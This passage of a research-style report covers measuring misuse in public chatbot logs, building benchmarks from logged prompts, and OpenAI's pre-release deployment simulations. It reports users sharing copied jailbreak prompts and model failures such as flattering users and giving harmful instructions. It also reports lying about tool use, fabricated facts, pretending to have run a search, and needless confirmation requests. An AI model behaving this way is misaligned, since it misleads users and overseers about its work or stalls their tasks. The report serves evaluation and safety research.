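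The largest re-analysis of LMSYS-Chat-1M, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), looks at hostility towards the chatbot. It uses lists of text patterns to search 1.5 million English user turns for insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules. The results agreed poorly with the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's classifier (kappa = 0.12). Of the checked turns flagged only by OpenAI's classifier, 8.1% were hostile towards the chatbot. Most of the others asked it to write something toxic about someone else.

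Better classifiers won't remove all of this disagreement. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes detectors that marked some ToxicChat prompts as harmful when people had labeled them harmless, including a request for a love story with a death in it. The researchers consider these results reasonable under the rules the detectors had learned, but counting correct labels can't settle which rules are right.

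### Who comes for which model

The rate also depends on which models a site offers. Zheng and colleagues counted conversations in which OpenAI's classifier flagged a user's message, and those in which it flagged a reply:

| Model | Conversations | Flagged user message | Flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
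| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Vicuna-33B accounts for 3% of the conversations in the log but at least 13% of the flagged ones. Its conversations are flagged at a higher rate than Vicuna-13B's, mostly because of sexual content.

There are several possible explanations. Vicuna-13B was the default, so it got the visitors who never chose a model, while people who wanted long erotic stories may have picked the larger Vicuna-33B. A few people or a script could have sent thousands of similar prompts, which Zheng and colleagues did not remove. Vicuna-33B may also have been more likely to continue the stories, which would give users a reason to send more. Without user identifiers or timestamps, outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

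Opening prompts offer a partial test, because users write them before the model has replied. Zeng and colleagues found that harassment flags on opening prompts ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across 24 models, while flags on later turns ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. The spread was still much wider for opening prompts than for later turns after they removed duplicates. They conclude that most of the difference between models comes from which users each model attracts. This is fairly convincing for harassment, but it doesn't directly explain Vicuna-33B's sexual content. A cleaner test would use only the randomly assigned battles, but the released records don't mark them.

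User hostility also varied with the model's replies. Users were hostile after 3.16% of the chatbot's apologies, compared with 1.66% of its other replies. Yet models that apologized more received less hostility overall. Both can be true if apologies tend to come in conversations that are already going badly and the models that apologize most attract calmer users. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that apologizing causes hostility.

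The table's figures for flagged replies are stronger evidence about the models themselves. Llama-2-13B-chat and Vicuna-13B received flagged messages at similar rates, but Vicuna-13B produced flagged replies about 15 times as often.

### Copied attempts to get round safeguards

Some users try to bypass a model's safeguards with instructions to ignore its rules. Most use instructions written by others. Zhao and colleagues found that a few widely shared prompts accounted for many of the attempts in WildChat, and that there were far fewer users than attempts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 turns that matched their patterns for such attempts, but only 2,199 distinct texts among them.

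A count of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how many people tried or how many methods they used. Researchers should also count opening prompts separately, because attempts to pressure the chatbot were about twice as common there as in second turns, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on.

Flagged replies in WildChat fell sharply after OpenAI updated its model in June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the update. That seems likely, although some users may also have left once their copied prompts stopped working. Averaging flagged replies over the whole log mixes models with different defences.

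### Correcting a flagged rate

A researcher who knows a classifier's precision and recall can estimate the true rate. Suppose a log has *N* records, of which *T* are unsafe. The classifier flags *F* records, and *C* of those flags are correct. Precision is *C*/*F* and recall is *C*/*T*. It follows that *C* = *F* × precision, and that *T* = *C* / recall. Substituting the first into the second and dividing by *N* gives:

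true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.36 and an adjusted recall of 0.67 for DiffusionDB's prompt detector, so the true rate of unsafe prompts is about 0.54 times the flagged rate. If the detector flags 5% of a set of prompts, about 2.7% of the set is unsafe.

The recall needed adjusting because flagged prompts made up half of the 2,000 labelled prompts but a much smaller share of the full log. The detector found 96% of the unsafe prompts in the sample, but each one it missed has to count for more when estimating recall for the full log. The published figures imply that the sample's 1,000 unflagged prompts included only about 16 unsafe ones, each of which counts about 11 times. With so few cases, chance alone could put the correction anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.65.

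The image detector has a precision of 0.315 and an adjusted recall of 0.304, which gives a correction of 1.04. Two thirds of its flags are wrong and it misses 70% of the unsafe images, but these errors happen to cancel out, so its flagged rate is almost exactly right. It would still do a poor job of removing unsafe images.

For OpenAI's classifier on ToxicChat, the correction is 84.3 / 11.7, or about 7.2, so it raises the rate instead of lowering it. This correction doesn't carry over to LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though that dataset comes from the same site. Zeng and colleagues report that the classifier flagged 4.03% of opening prompts in English there. Multiplying by 7.2 would make 29% of them toxic, but human annotators labeled only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts as toxic. The classifier flagged about 1% of the ToxicChat prompts, so either the classifier or the prompts must have differed between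 the two datasets.

Precision is especially hard to transfer between logs because it depends on how common unsafe records are. A classifier that finds 80% of unsafe records and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones has a precision of 82% in a log where 10% of records are unsafe, but only 29% in a log where 1% are. Applying the first log's correction to the second would give an estimate of 2.8% unsafe, almost three times the true rate.

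The correction also fails when nobody has measured recall properly. Zheng and colleagues, for example, tested classifiers on messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had missed. This works well for comparing classifiers on hard cases, but recall calculated from those messages would greatly underestimate recall on ordinary messages.

Checking only flagged records cannot measure recall, the share of actual cases that the detectors catch. Zeng and colleagues' two detectors flagged 3.00% of user turns as mistreatment. After a language model checked samples of those flags, the researchers lowered the figure to 0.90%, which estimates only the mistreatment that the detectors correctly caught. One of the researchers also read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found some form of mistreatment in four. The sample is tiny, but even the low end of its margin of error, 5.5%, would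 mean that the detectors missed more cases than they found.

The precision and recall in the formula should therefore come from the same log and unit as the flagged rate. If the labelled sample has only a few missed cases, the margin of error matters more than the corrected figure.

### What companies report

AI companies can see far more misuse than any public log contains, but they mostly publish counts. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update).

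An almost eightfold rise in bans over six months probably doesn't mean that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic may have had more users, improved its detection or caught large batches of fake accounts. The bans also cover people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside these figures, so readers can't calculate a rate from them.

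Users appealed 398,000 bans, either the latest ones or earlier ones, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the same period, or about one for every nine appeals. This ratio doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed, and people who run fake accounts have little reason to.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079. The two services differ in size and in what people upload, so these counts don't show that ChatGPT's users are more likely to misuse it. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images, and a text log can't contain those files.

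Companies also use more kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports, blocklists and human review in addition to automatic classifiers. OpenAI's counts could therefore rise because more people report what they see.

OpenAI's published rates for signs of suicidal thinking measure distress, not misuse, but they show how much a rate depends on whether it counts users or messages. Cyber Daily quotes the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The user rate is three times as high, despite its narrower definition, because one such conversation in a week is enough to count a person.

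*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates a national total by applying the 0.15% to other chatbots as well. It acknowledges that this becomes riskier as OpenAI's share of users falls. Any misuse rate from one company would have the same problem, since even the models on a single website differed so much.

### Why severe misuse hardly shows

A use that occurs once in a million conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of a million. If a reader checks *n* random records and finds no case of a use, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) uses it for a mental health chatbot, where clinicians read 600 random conversations looking for users at risk who had received no crisis information. With no such case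 among the 600, the upper limit is 0.5%.

Even reading a million conversations without error could therefore only lower the limit to about three in a million. A hypothetical service with a billion conversations a month could still have 3,000 cases a month at that rate. A classifier doesn't solve the problem, because one that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case of a use that occurs once in a million conversations.

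Publishers also remove some of the worst material. According to the dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, its maintainers removed all 60,854 conversations, out of 4,804,190, that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for sexual content involving minors. Even the "full" version of the log therefore can't be used to measure how common such requests were. *sharetrawl* also screens out child abuse material.

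Other severe misuse is visible but looks harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam whose operators approached American men in medical professions by replying to their posts about golf. The operators used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. A friendly comment about golf contains nothing for a classifier to flag, and OpenAI could identify the scam only by connecting the messages with the operators' activity elsewhere, which public logs rarely allow.

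People planning a serious crime also have good reason to avoid a chatbot if they are told their conversations will be published. They can use a private account or run an open model on their own computer. A public log can therefore contain plenty of erotica and crude jokes but miss the few users most likely to cause severe harm.

It is less clear how recording affects everyone else. *ShareChat* warns that people may behave better when they know they are being observed, which would lower the flagged rate. But Gupta and colleagues wonder how many WildChat users read or understood the agreement, and it can't have changed the behaviour of users who clicked past it without reading.

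WildChat has a higher flagged rate than ShareChat despite asking for consent twice. The two logs also differ in who used the chatbots and how conversations were added, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of recording. An experiment could separate these effects by showing a more prominent notice to randomly chosen visitors, then comparing them with other visitors on what they asked for and how many left without asking anything.

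## Comparing benchmarks with user requests and building tests from logs

Researchers can use a log to check whether a benchmark tests what people ask for. They sort the benchmark's items and the log's requests into the same categories and compare the shares. They can also build a test from the log's prompts, although the prompts in such tests are usually much harder than those in the log as a whole.

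### Checking what a benchmark covers

The comparison works only if the same classifier labels both sets using the same definitions. It should cover the purpose and form of a request as well as its topic. Suppose a benchmark on housing law includes a four-option multiple-choice question about how many days' notice a landlord must give before an inspection. The tenant with the broken boiler wanted a firm letter. Both requests are about housing, but a model could pick the right number of days and still write a poor letter.

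Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared the topic, intent and form of users' questions about climate change with those of benchmark questions. They took 1,706 opening prompts from WildChat, 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,033 from ClimateQ&A, a chatbot that answers the French public's questions about climate. The benchmark was ClimaQA, a set of 3,083 graduate-level questions that language models generated from textbooks.

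A language model gave each question up to three labels for its topic, three for its intent and three for the form of answer it called for, with the most relevant first. If a question had two topics, the first counted for two thirds and the second for one third. With three, the weights were a half, a third and a sixth. The researchers then compared the shares using cosine similarity:

cos = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (√Σ*p*ᵢ² × √Σ*q*ᵢ²)

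Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of category *i* in the two sets. The result is 1 if the shares match and 0 if the sets have no category in common. The three sets of user questions had topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with each other, but the benchmark was very different:

| | More common in ClimaQA | More common among users |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science and climate processes, by about 63 percentage points | Climate policy, the energy transition |
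| Intent | Looking up a fact, by about 40 points | General advice, practical writing |
| Form of answer | A single value or name, a brief statement, multiple choice | A paragraph, a longer explanation, a list |

The differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science. Adding policy questions in the same short format would therefore fix only part of the mismatch.

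The study is good evidence about ClimaQA but weaker evidence about climate benchmarks in general, because it examines only that one, which tests graduate-level science. Half of the user questions come from a single French service. Still, the three sources attract different people, and their topics are similar, so the result is less likely to be specific to one log.

Users' questions rarely come with reference answers, so the researchers suggest writing new benchmark questions from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports' topics have a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with those of the three sets of user questions. This would help test questions about facts and policy, but the reports don't provide reference answers for writing requests, such as a speech for a school assembly.

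### Common uses that lack a benchmark

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers to find tasks that ChatGPT could do in half the time, and sorted these into six capabilities. They then applied these capabilities to Anthropic's statistics on more than four million Claude prompts, which Anthropic had matched to job tasks. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use. The table shows each capability's share of use in those 100 tasks and the benchmark that Miller and Tang considered closest to it. The shares overlap because one task can need several capabilities.

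| Capability | Share of use | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Writing and ideas | 25.5% | Creative writing votes on Chatbot Arena |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

Miller and Tang's method partly explains the apparently serious lack of a widely used benchmark for reviewing work, which includes correcting homework or commenting on the tone of an email. A task could count under several capabilities, but they assigned each benchmark to only one. Fixing errors in existing software counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work, while SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, counts only as technical assistance. The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger for emails and essays than for code.

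Some of the benchmarks also match the tasks only loosely. MRCR tests whether a model can find passages hidden in a long text, which is quite different from deciding which parts of a report a manager needs to read. None of the four benchmarks directly measures how much time an answer saves, although the tasks were chosen based on time savings.

A taxonomy can reveal only the gaps its creators thought to name. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) instead use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts. They measure how strongly a benchmark's text activates each concept, relative to the average concept. In ten common benchmarks, a few concepts, such as English football, received heavy coverage, while 314 were missing. One of the least covered was keeping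 professional boundaries in role play, although role play is a familiar request in the public logs. The method doesn't show whether anyone needs a missing concept, so it is most useful for suggesting categories to look for in a log.

### What changes when people ask the questions

Most benchmarks give the model a complete question, but users often leave something out. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured the effect with 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models. In the main study, they recruited 650 people to answer some questions alone and others with a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer and could not copy and paste the question. The researchers also gave each model every full question 50 times and let it answer in its own words.

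| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78–81% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 41–45% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28–40% | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 46–55% | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79% | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

The ranges for people alone show the results of the two groups, one for each model. The columns for people with a model cover those who could use it straight away. On average, GPT-4o did about 25 percentage points better than Llama when the models worked alone, but only 9 points better when people used them. Among people who had to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, the gap was 5 points. A company that compared only the models' own scores could easily overestimate how much more its staff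 would gain from GPT-4o.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, in that the user asked nearly the original question and submitted the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. The user had ignored a correct answer from GPT-4o in only 36% of them. In the rest, GPT-4o had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out information, such as a number in a maths problem.

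The ban on copying probably exaggerates the effect, because a student with homework can paste the question or photograph it. Both models also date from 2024, and a newer one might reply with a question about the missing number. But the study shows that a benchmark can be improved simply by letting models answer freely. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When they could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

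Studies with people are expensive, so the researchers also had GPT-4o play the user. This simulated user made too few human mistakes and so overestimated how well people would do. After it was trained on real conversations, its results for new questions put to GPT-4o correlated with people's at 0.63, up from 0.41. Simulated users are therefore helpful for trying out a test, but not accurate enough to replace people.

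### Turning a log into a test

Building a test from a log usually takes five steps:

1. Filter out prompts that the test can't use, such as greetings or requests in languages that the judges don't read.
2. Remove duplicates, and limit how many prompts come from one user.
3. Select prompts, either at random or for a quality such as difficulty.
4. Write criteria for a good answer.
5. Score the answers, and check a sample of the scores against human judgments.

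In 2023, the LMSYS-Chat-1M team selected prompts for Arena-Hard-200 by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how well each would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They kept the 200 prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-4 all rated at least 9 out of 10, and used GPT-4 to grade models' answers. To check the ratings, the team compared users' votes on 50 highly rated prompts and 50 low-rated ones. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 52% of the first group and 22% of the second. Highly rated prompts therefore separated those two models better, but this doesn't show that the whole test ranks models as users would.

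In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues tested that directly with a 500-prompt successor, Arena-Hard-Auto. They started with 200,000 prompts from the Arena site, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then took two prompts from each of 250 random topics.

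To score a model, GPT-4 Turbo writes its own solution and then compares the model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. It makes each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with the ranking from Arena votes, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

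Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result was 0.932, which means a model's rank was typically about two places from its rank by votes. It rose to 0.986 when Li and colleagues used votes on hard prompts and adjusted both rankings for the length and formatting of the answers.

In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a similar test from WildChat. They removed toxic and non-English conversations, those with more than five turns, and very short or very long prompts. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped any that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, roughly keeping WildChat's original mix of categories, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

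Each WildBench task has a checklist of five to ten questions that two models wrote and people reviewed. For an essay on the G20 summit, the questions cover whether the text has more than 1,200 words and refers to ancient Indian history, as the user requested. GPT-4 Turbo uses the checklist to grade an answer from 1 to 10, or to compare it with answers from three other models of different strengths. In a comparison, a slight win can count as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

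The comparisons had a correlation with Arena ratings of 0.98 for the six best models and 0.97 for all 14. Both are high, but with only six models, a single unusual one could change the first figure considerably. The models' scores date from when GPT-4o was the leading model and are now only of historical interest.

WildSEEK, released in August 2026, looks for particular failures and doesn't try to rank models by general quality. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, labelled 3,077 requests for information by hand. The requests come from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and a survey in which 1,000 people donated up to ten prompts each. Nearly all concern subjects where a bad answer could do harm, such as health, money or law. The researchers separated "factoid" questions, which one reliable source could answer, from "analytical" ones that call for judgment or advice. They tested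 GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and found these average failure rates:

| Failure | Factoid | Analytical |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without suitable warnings or referral to a professional | 7.3% | 21.3% |
| An answer unsafe for vulnerable people, such as children | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Assuming that US laws or customs apply | 9.9% | 8.7% |
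| Claiming human feelings or an inner life | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| Giving usable instructions for causing harm | 4.0% | 5.2% |

A benchmark of short factual questions would miss the largest difference in this table, the missing warnings in answers to analytical questions. But the rates don't apply to all requests for information, because the test focuses on risky subjects by design. Ceron and colleagues estimate that only 37% of information requests in the four sources concern those subjects.

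The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.75 on 222 answers that two of the researchers labelled. If those figures held for every type of failure, the true rates would be about 1.16 times those in the table. The researchers revised the judge's instructions to improve its results, so it may do somewhat worse on new answers.

### Why hard prompts are not typical prompts

A test that drops easy requests no longer represents the log it came from. Test builders drop them because most models handle them well, so they are of little use for telling which model is better.

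Suppose that 90% of requests are easy and two models each succeed on 98% of them. On the hard 10%, one model succeeds 60% of the time and the other succeeds 40% of the time. Their overall success rates are 94.2% and 92.2%. If their results are independent, a random sample needs about 1,200 prompts for that 2-point difference to exceed the margin of error, while a sample of hard prompts needs only about 50. But the 20-point gap on hard prompts is ten times as large as the gap an ordinary user would experience.

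Li and colleagues chose 250 WildChat prompts with their selection method and another 250 at random. The model ranking from the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.915 with Arena votes, compared with 0.455 for the random ones.

The random prompts did more than add noise, although the results seem to argue strongly for selecting hard prompts. Random prompts still separated 75.6% of model pairs with confidence, meaning that the two models' margins of error did not overlap, but they often put the models in a different order from the Arena's. Length or style may have affected the judge's choices on easy prompts, or some models may be better at ordinary requests than their Arena rank suggests. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and the second would be a good reason to keep a random sample.

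A benchmark can match a log's mix of categories and still differ from what users typically ask. Lin and colleagues rightly criticize Arena-Hard because coding and debugging make up more than 57% of it. WildBench has a more balanced mix, but its writing tasks are harder than typical writing requests, and WildChat, the log it draws from, contains more programming and fiction than ordinary ChatGPT use. A developer who wants to know how often customers will get a bad answer needs a random sample of requests, reweighted if necessary. Hard prompts are better for choosing between two strong models.

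### Answers that have no key

Unlike most maths problems, a letter to a landlord has no single right answer. Checklists help because they turn parts of the request into questions that a judge can answer consistently. In one comparison, they slightly raised WildBench's correlation with Arena ratings, from 0.905 to 0.925. Judging still involves taste, since the checklist for the G20 essay also includes a question about whether the language is "beautiful and poetic".

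Model judges have their own biases. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Adjusting for length and formatting removed this advantage. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did. Replacing it with Claude 3 Opus lowered the benchmark's correlation with Arena votes from 0.932 to 0.770, while combining the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it to 0.965.

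Agreement with votes isn't always the right goal. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may vote for the answer that encourages them. Ceron and colleagues would count that answer as a failure if it sacrificed accuracy to flatter the user. Their approach can catch harm that voters like or don't notice, but it relies on the researchers' values. They acknowledge that other people might care less about warnings and more about letting users decide for themselves. Researchers who use such criteria should therefore publish them, along with examples of borderline answers.

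### When test prompts leak into training data

Developers train models on public logs, so a model may have already seen the prompts in a test built from one. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained a chatbot on their own log, WildChat. The LMSYS-Chat-1M team also warns that visitors may have typed questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench into its log. A model trained on that log could then get misleadingly high scores on those benchmarks.

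Leaked prompts without an answer key do less damage than a leaked multiple-choice exam with one, because a model can't memorize the correct choices. But a developer can have a strong model answer the leaked prompts and train a new model on its answers. The new model may then do well on the test without getting better at similar requests.

Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations, about 1.4% of the total, from the first WildChat release for use in WildBench. This precaution is sensible but doesn't fully protect the test. Some WildChat users sent nearly the same prompt many times, so the public log may contain close copies of held-back conversations. It would be safer to hold back every conversation from any user included in the test. Lin and colleagues also published a set of WildBench tasks, which future models could learn from.

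Replacing the prompts regularly is a better long-term solution. WildBench had two versions in the spring of 2024, each based on a different version of WildChat. Selecting prompts is cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that rating 200,000 of them would cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo and about $45 with an open model. Getting recent, unpublished prompts is harder. If a model does much better on old prompts than on equally difficult new ones, a leak is a likely explanation.

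### Prompts from people who came to compare models

Many Arena visitors come to compare models, so they may ask riddles and trick questions that they wouldn't otherwise need answered. This matters less for some subjects, such as climate. In the climate study, the topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M closely matched those in WildChat and ClimateQ&A, so people who came to compare models apparently asked about much the same climate issues as other users. But the overall mix of requests differs. Ceron and colleagues classed 42% of the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M as requests for information, compared with 74% of those donated in the survey.

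A high correlation with Arena votes doesn't resolve this objection. Arena-Hard-Auto takes its prompts from the same site as the votes, so if Arena visitors are unusual, the prompts and votes will be unusual in similar ways. WildBench's agreement with the votes is somewhat better evidence because its prompts come from another service, but the voters are still Arena visitors. A company could run a stronger check by asking a random sample of its customers to compare two answers to their own requests and checking whether the test's results match their choices.

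### Tests that should differ from common use

Some benchmarks should not resemble a log. A laboratory choosing an assistant for its climate scientists may learn more from ClimaQA than from the public's questions. A random sample of about 1,000 prompts is also a poor test of how an assistant handles rare requests, since it will probably include none. WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto are even less suitable for measuring misuse because they exclude toxic or offensive prompts.

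Rare failures can matter more than common ones. If one conversation in 100 contains a bad recipe that wastes €5 of food, and one in a million contains medical advice that causes €10 million of harm, the average cost per conversation is 5 cents for the recipes and €10 for the medical advice. If a test weighted failures only by how often they occur, the recipes would determine almost all of the score.

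To test for dangerous abilities, researchers have to write prompts themselves or work with experts who can. The results show what a model can do when someone asks, but not how often people ask, so a high score is not evidence that misuse is common. A low rate of flagged entries in a log is also not evidence that the model lacks the ability. Invented prompts may also be easier for a model to recognize as a test, which could change its behaviour.

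WildSEEK's check for harmful instructions partly bridges the gap, because it uses real questions and looks for answers that someone could misuse. The three models failed it about 4.6% of the time. But most of the people who wrote those questions were probably not trying to hurt anyone. Someone trying to cause harm could rephrase a refused request many times or split it into harmless-looking parts, and a test that sends each question once can't measure how often those tactics would work.

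## Estimating how a new model will behave from logged conversations

Deployment simulation is an attempt to estimate, before a model is released, how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. Tests built from difficult prompts can't supply that number. The developer gives the new model the openings of real past conversations, examines its replies, and uses the share of bad ones as a forecast. OpenAI has tried this with its own private traffic and with WildChat, and checked both sets of forecasts against what happened after release.

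### How a simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list yet.
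4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model apply it to every reply. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The tenant who asked for an email about the boiler then asked for a firmer version. If the simulation picks the second request, the new model receives both requests and the old model's email, then writes its own firmer version. If it also says it has already sent the email to the landlord, a grader would mark the reply as claiming work the model hasn't done. The simulation ends with that reply, so it can't show whether the tenant would have believed the claim. OpenAI's researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but the forecasts didn't meaningfully improve.

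Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. A grader that flags too many replies as misbehavior will inflate both the forecast and the later rate. A good match therefore shows that the simulation can predict the graders' results, but not necessarily how often the model misbehaves.

### Forecasts from private traffic

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misalignment, such as inventing the result of a web search.

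They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for the existing test.

Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the existing test. Three of the existing test's six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7. The 1.5-fold cutoff also makes the simulation look more accurate than it would be in practice, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and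 the existing test in 16, so a developer can expect the simulation to be right about three times in four.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error, but the worst errors were about ten times larger.

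### No better than assuming nothing changes

An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it had no overall advantage (*p* = 0.66). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
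| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, while using the old model's rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low. The forecast for lying about tools was nearly exact, even though the real rate had tripled.

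The overall verdict depends heavily on the scoring rule. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

score = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

where *p* is the predicted rate and *K* is the number of marked replies among *N* real ones. A lower score is better. Common behaviours dominate the average, because a wrong forecast for them misplaces far more replies. Fabricated facts alone cost the simulation more than its whole deficit across the 20 behaviours, so leaving that one out would put it ahead. Leaving out lying about tools would put it much further behind. With so few behaviours deciding the result, the test neither establishes an advantage over the simple forecast nor rules one out.

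Only the first set of forecasts was made before GPT-5.4's release. The researchers registered it on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, one of which had put the old model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. On the final figures, the simulation beats the test made from difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers warn against treating this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative.

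To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the kind of openings were the same, so any difference from its actual rates had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions accounted for most of the largest errors. If they had been simulated perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and the real product's. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for a later model can show whether the fix worked.

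### The same test with WildChat

Outsiders can't sample private traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat. They took 100,000 random conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to every one, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates on ChatGPT.

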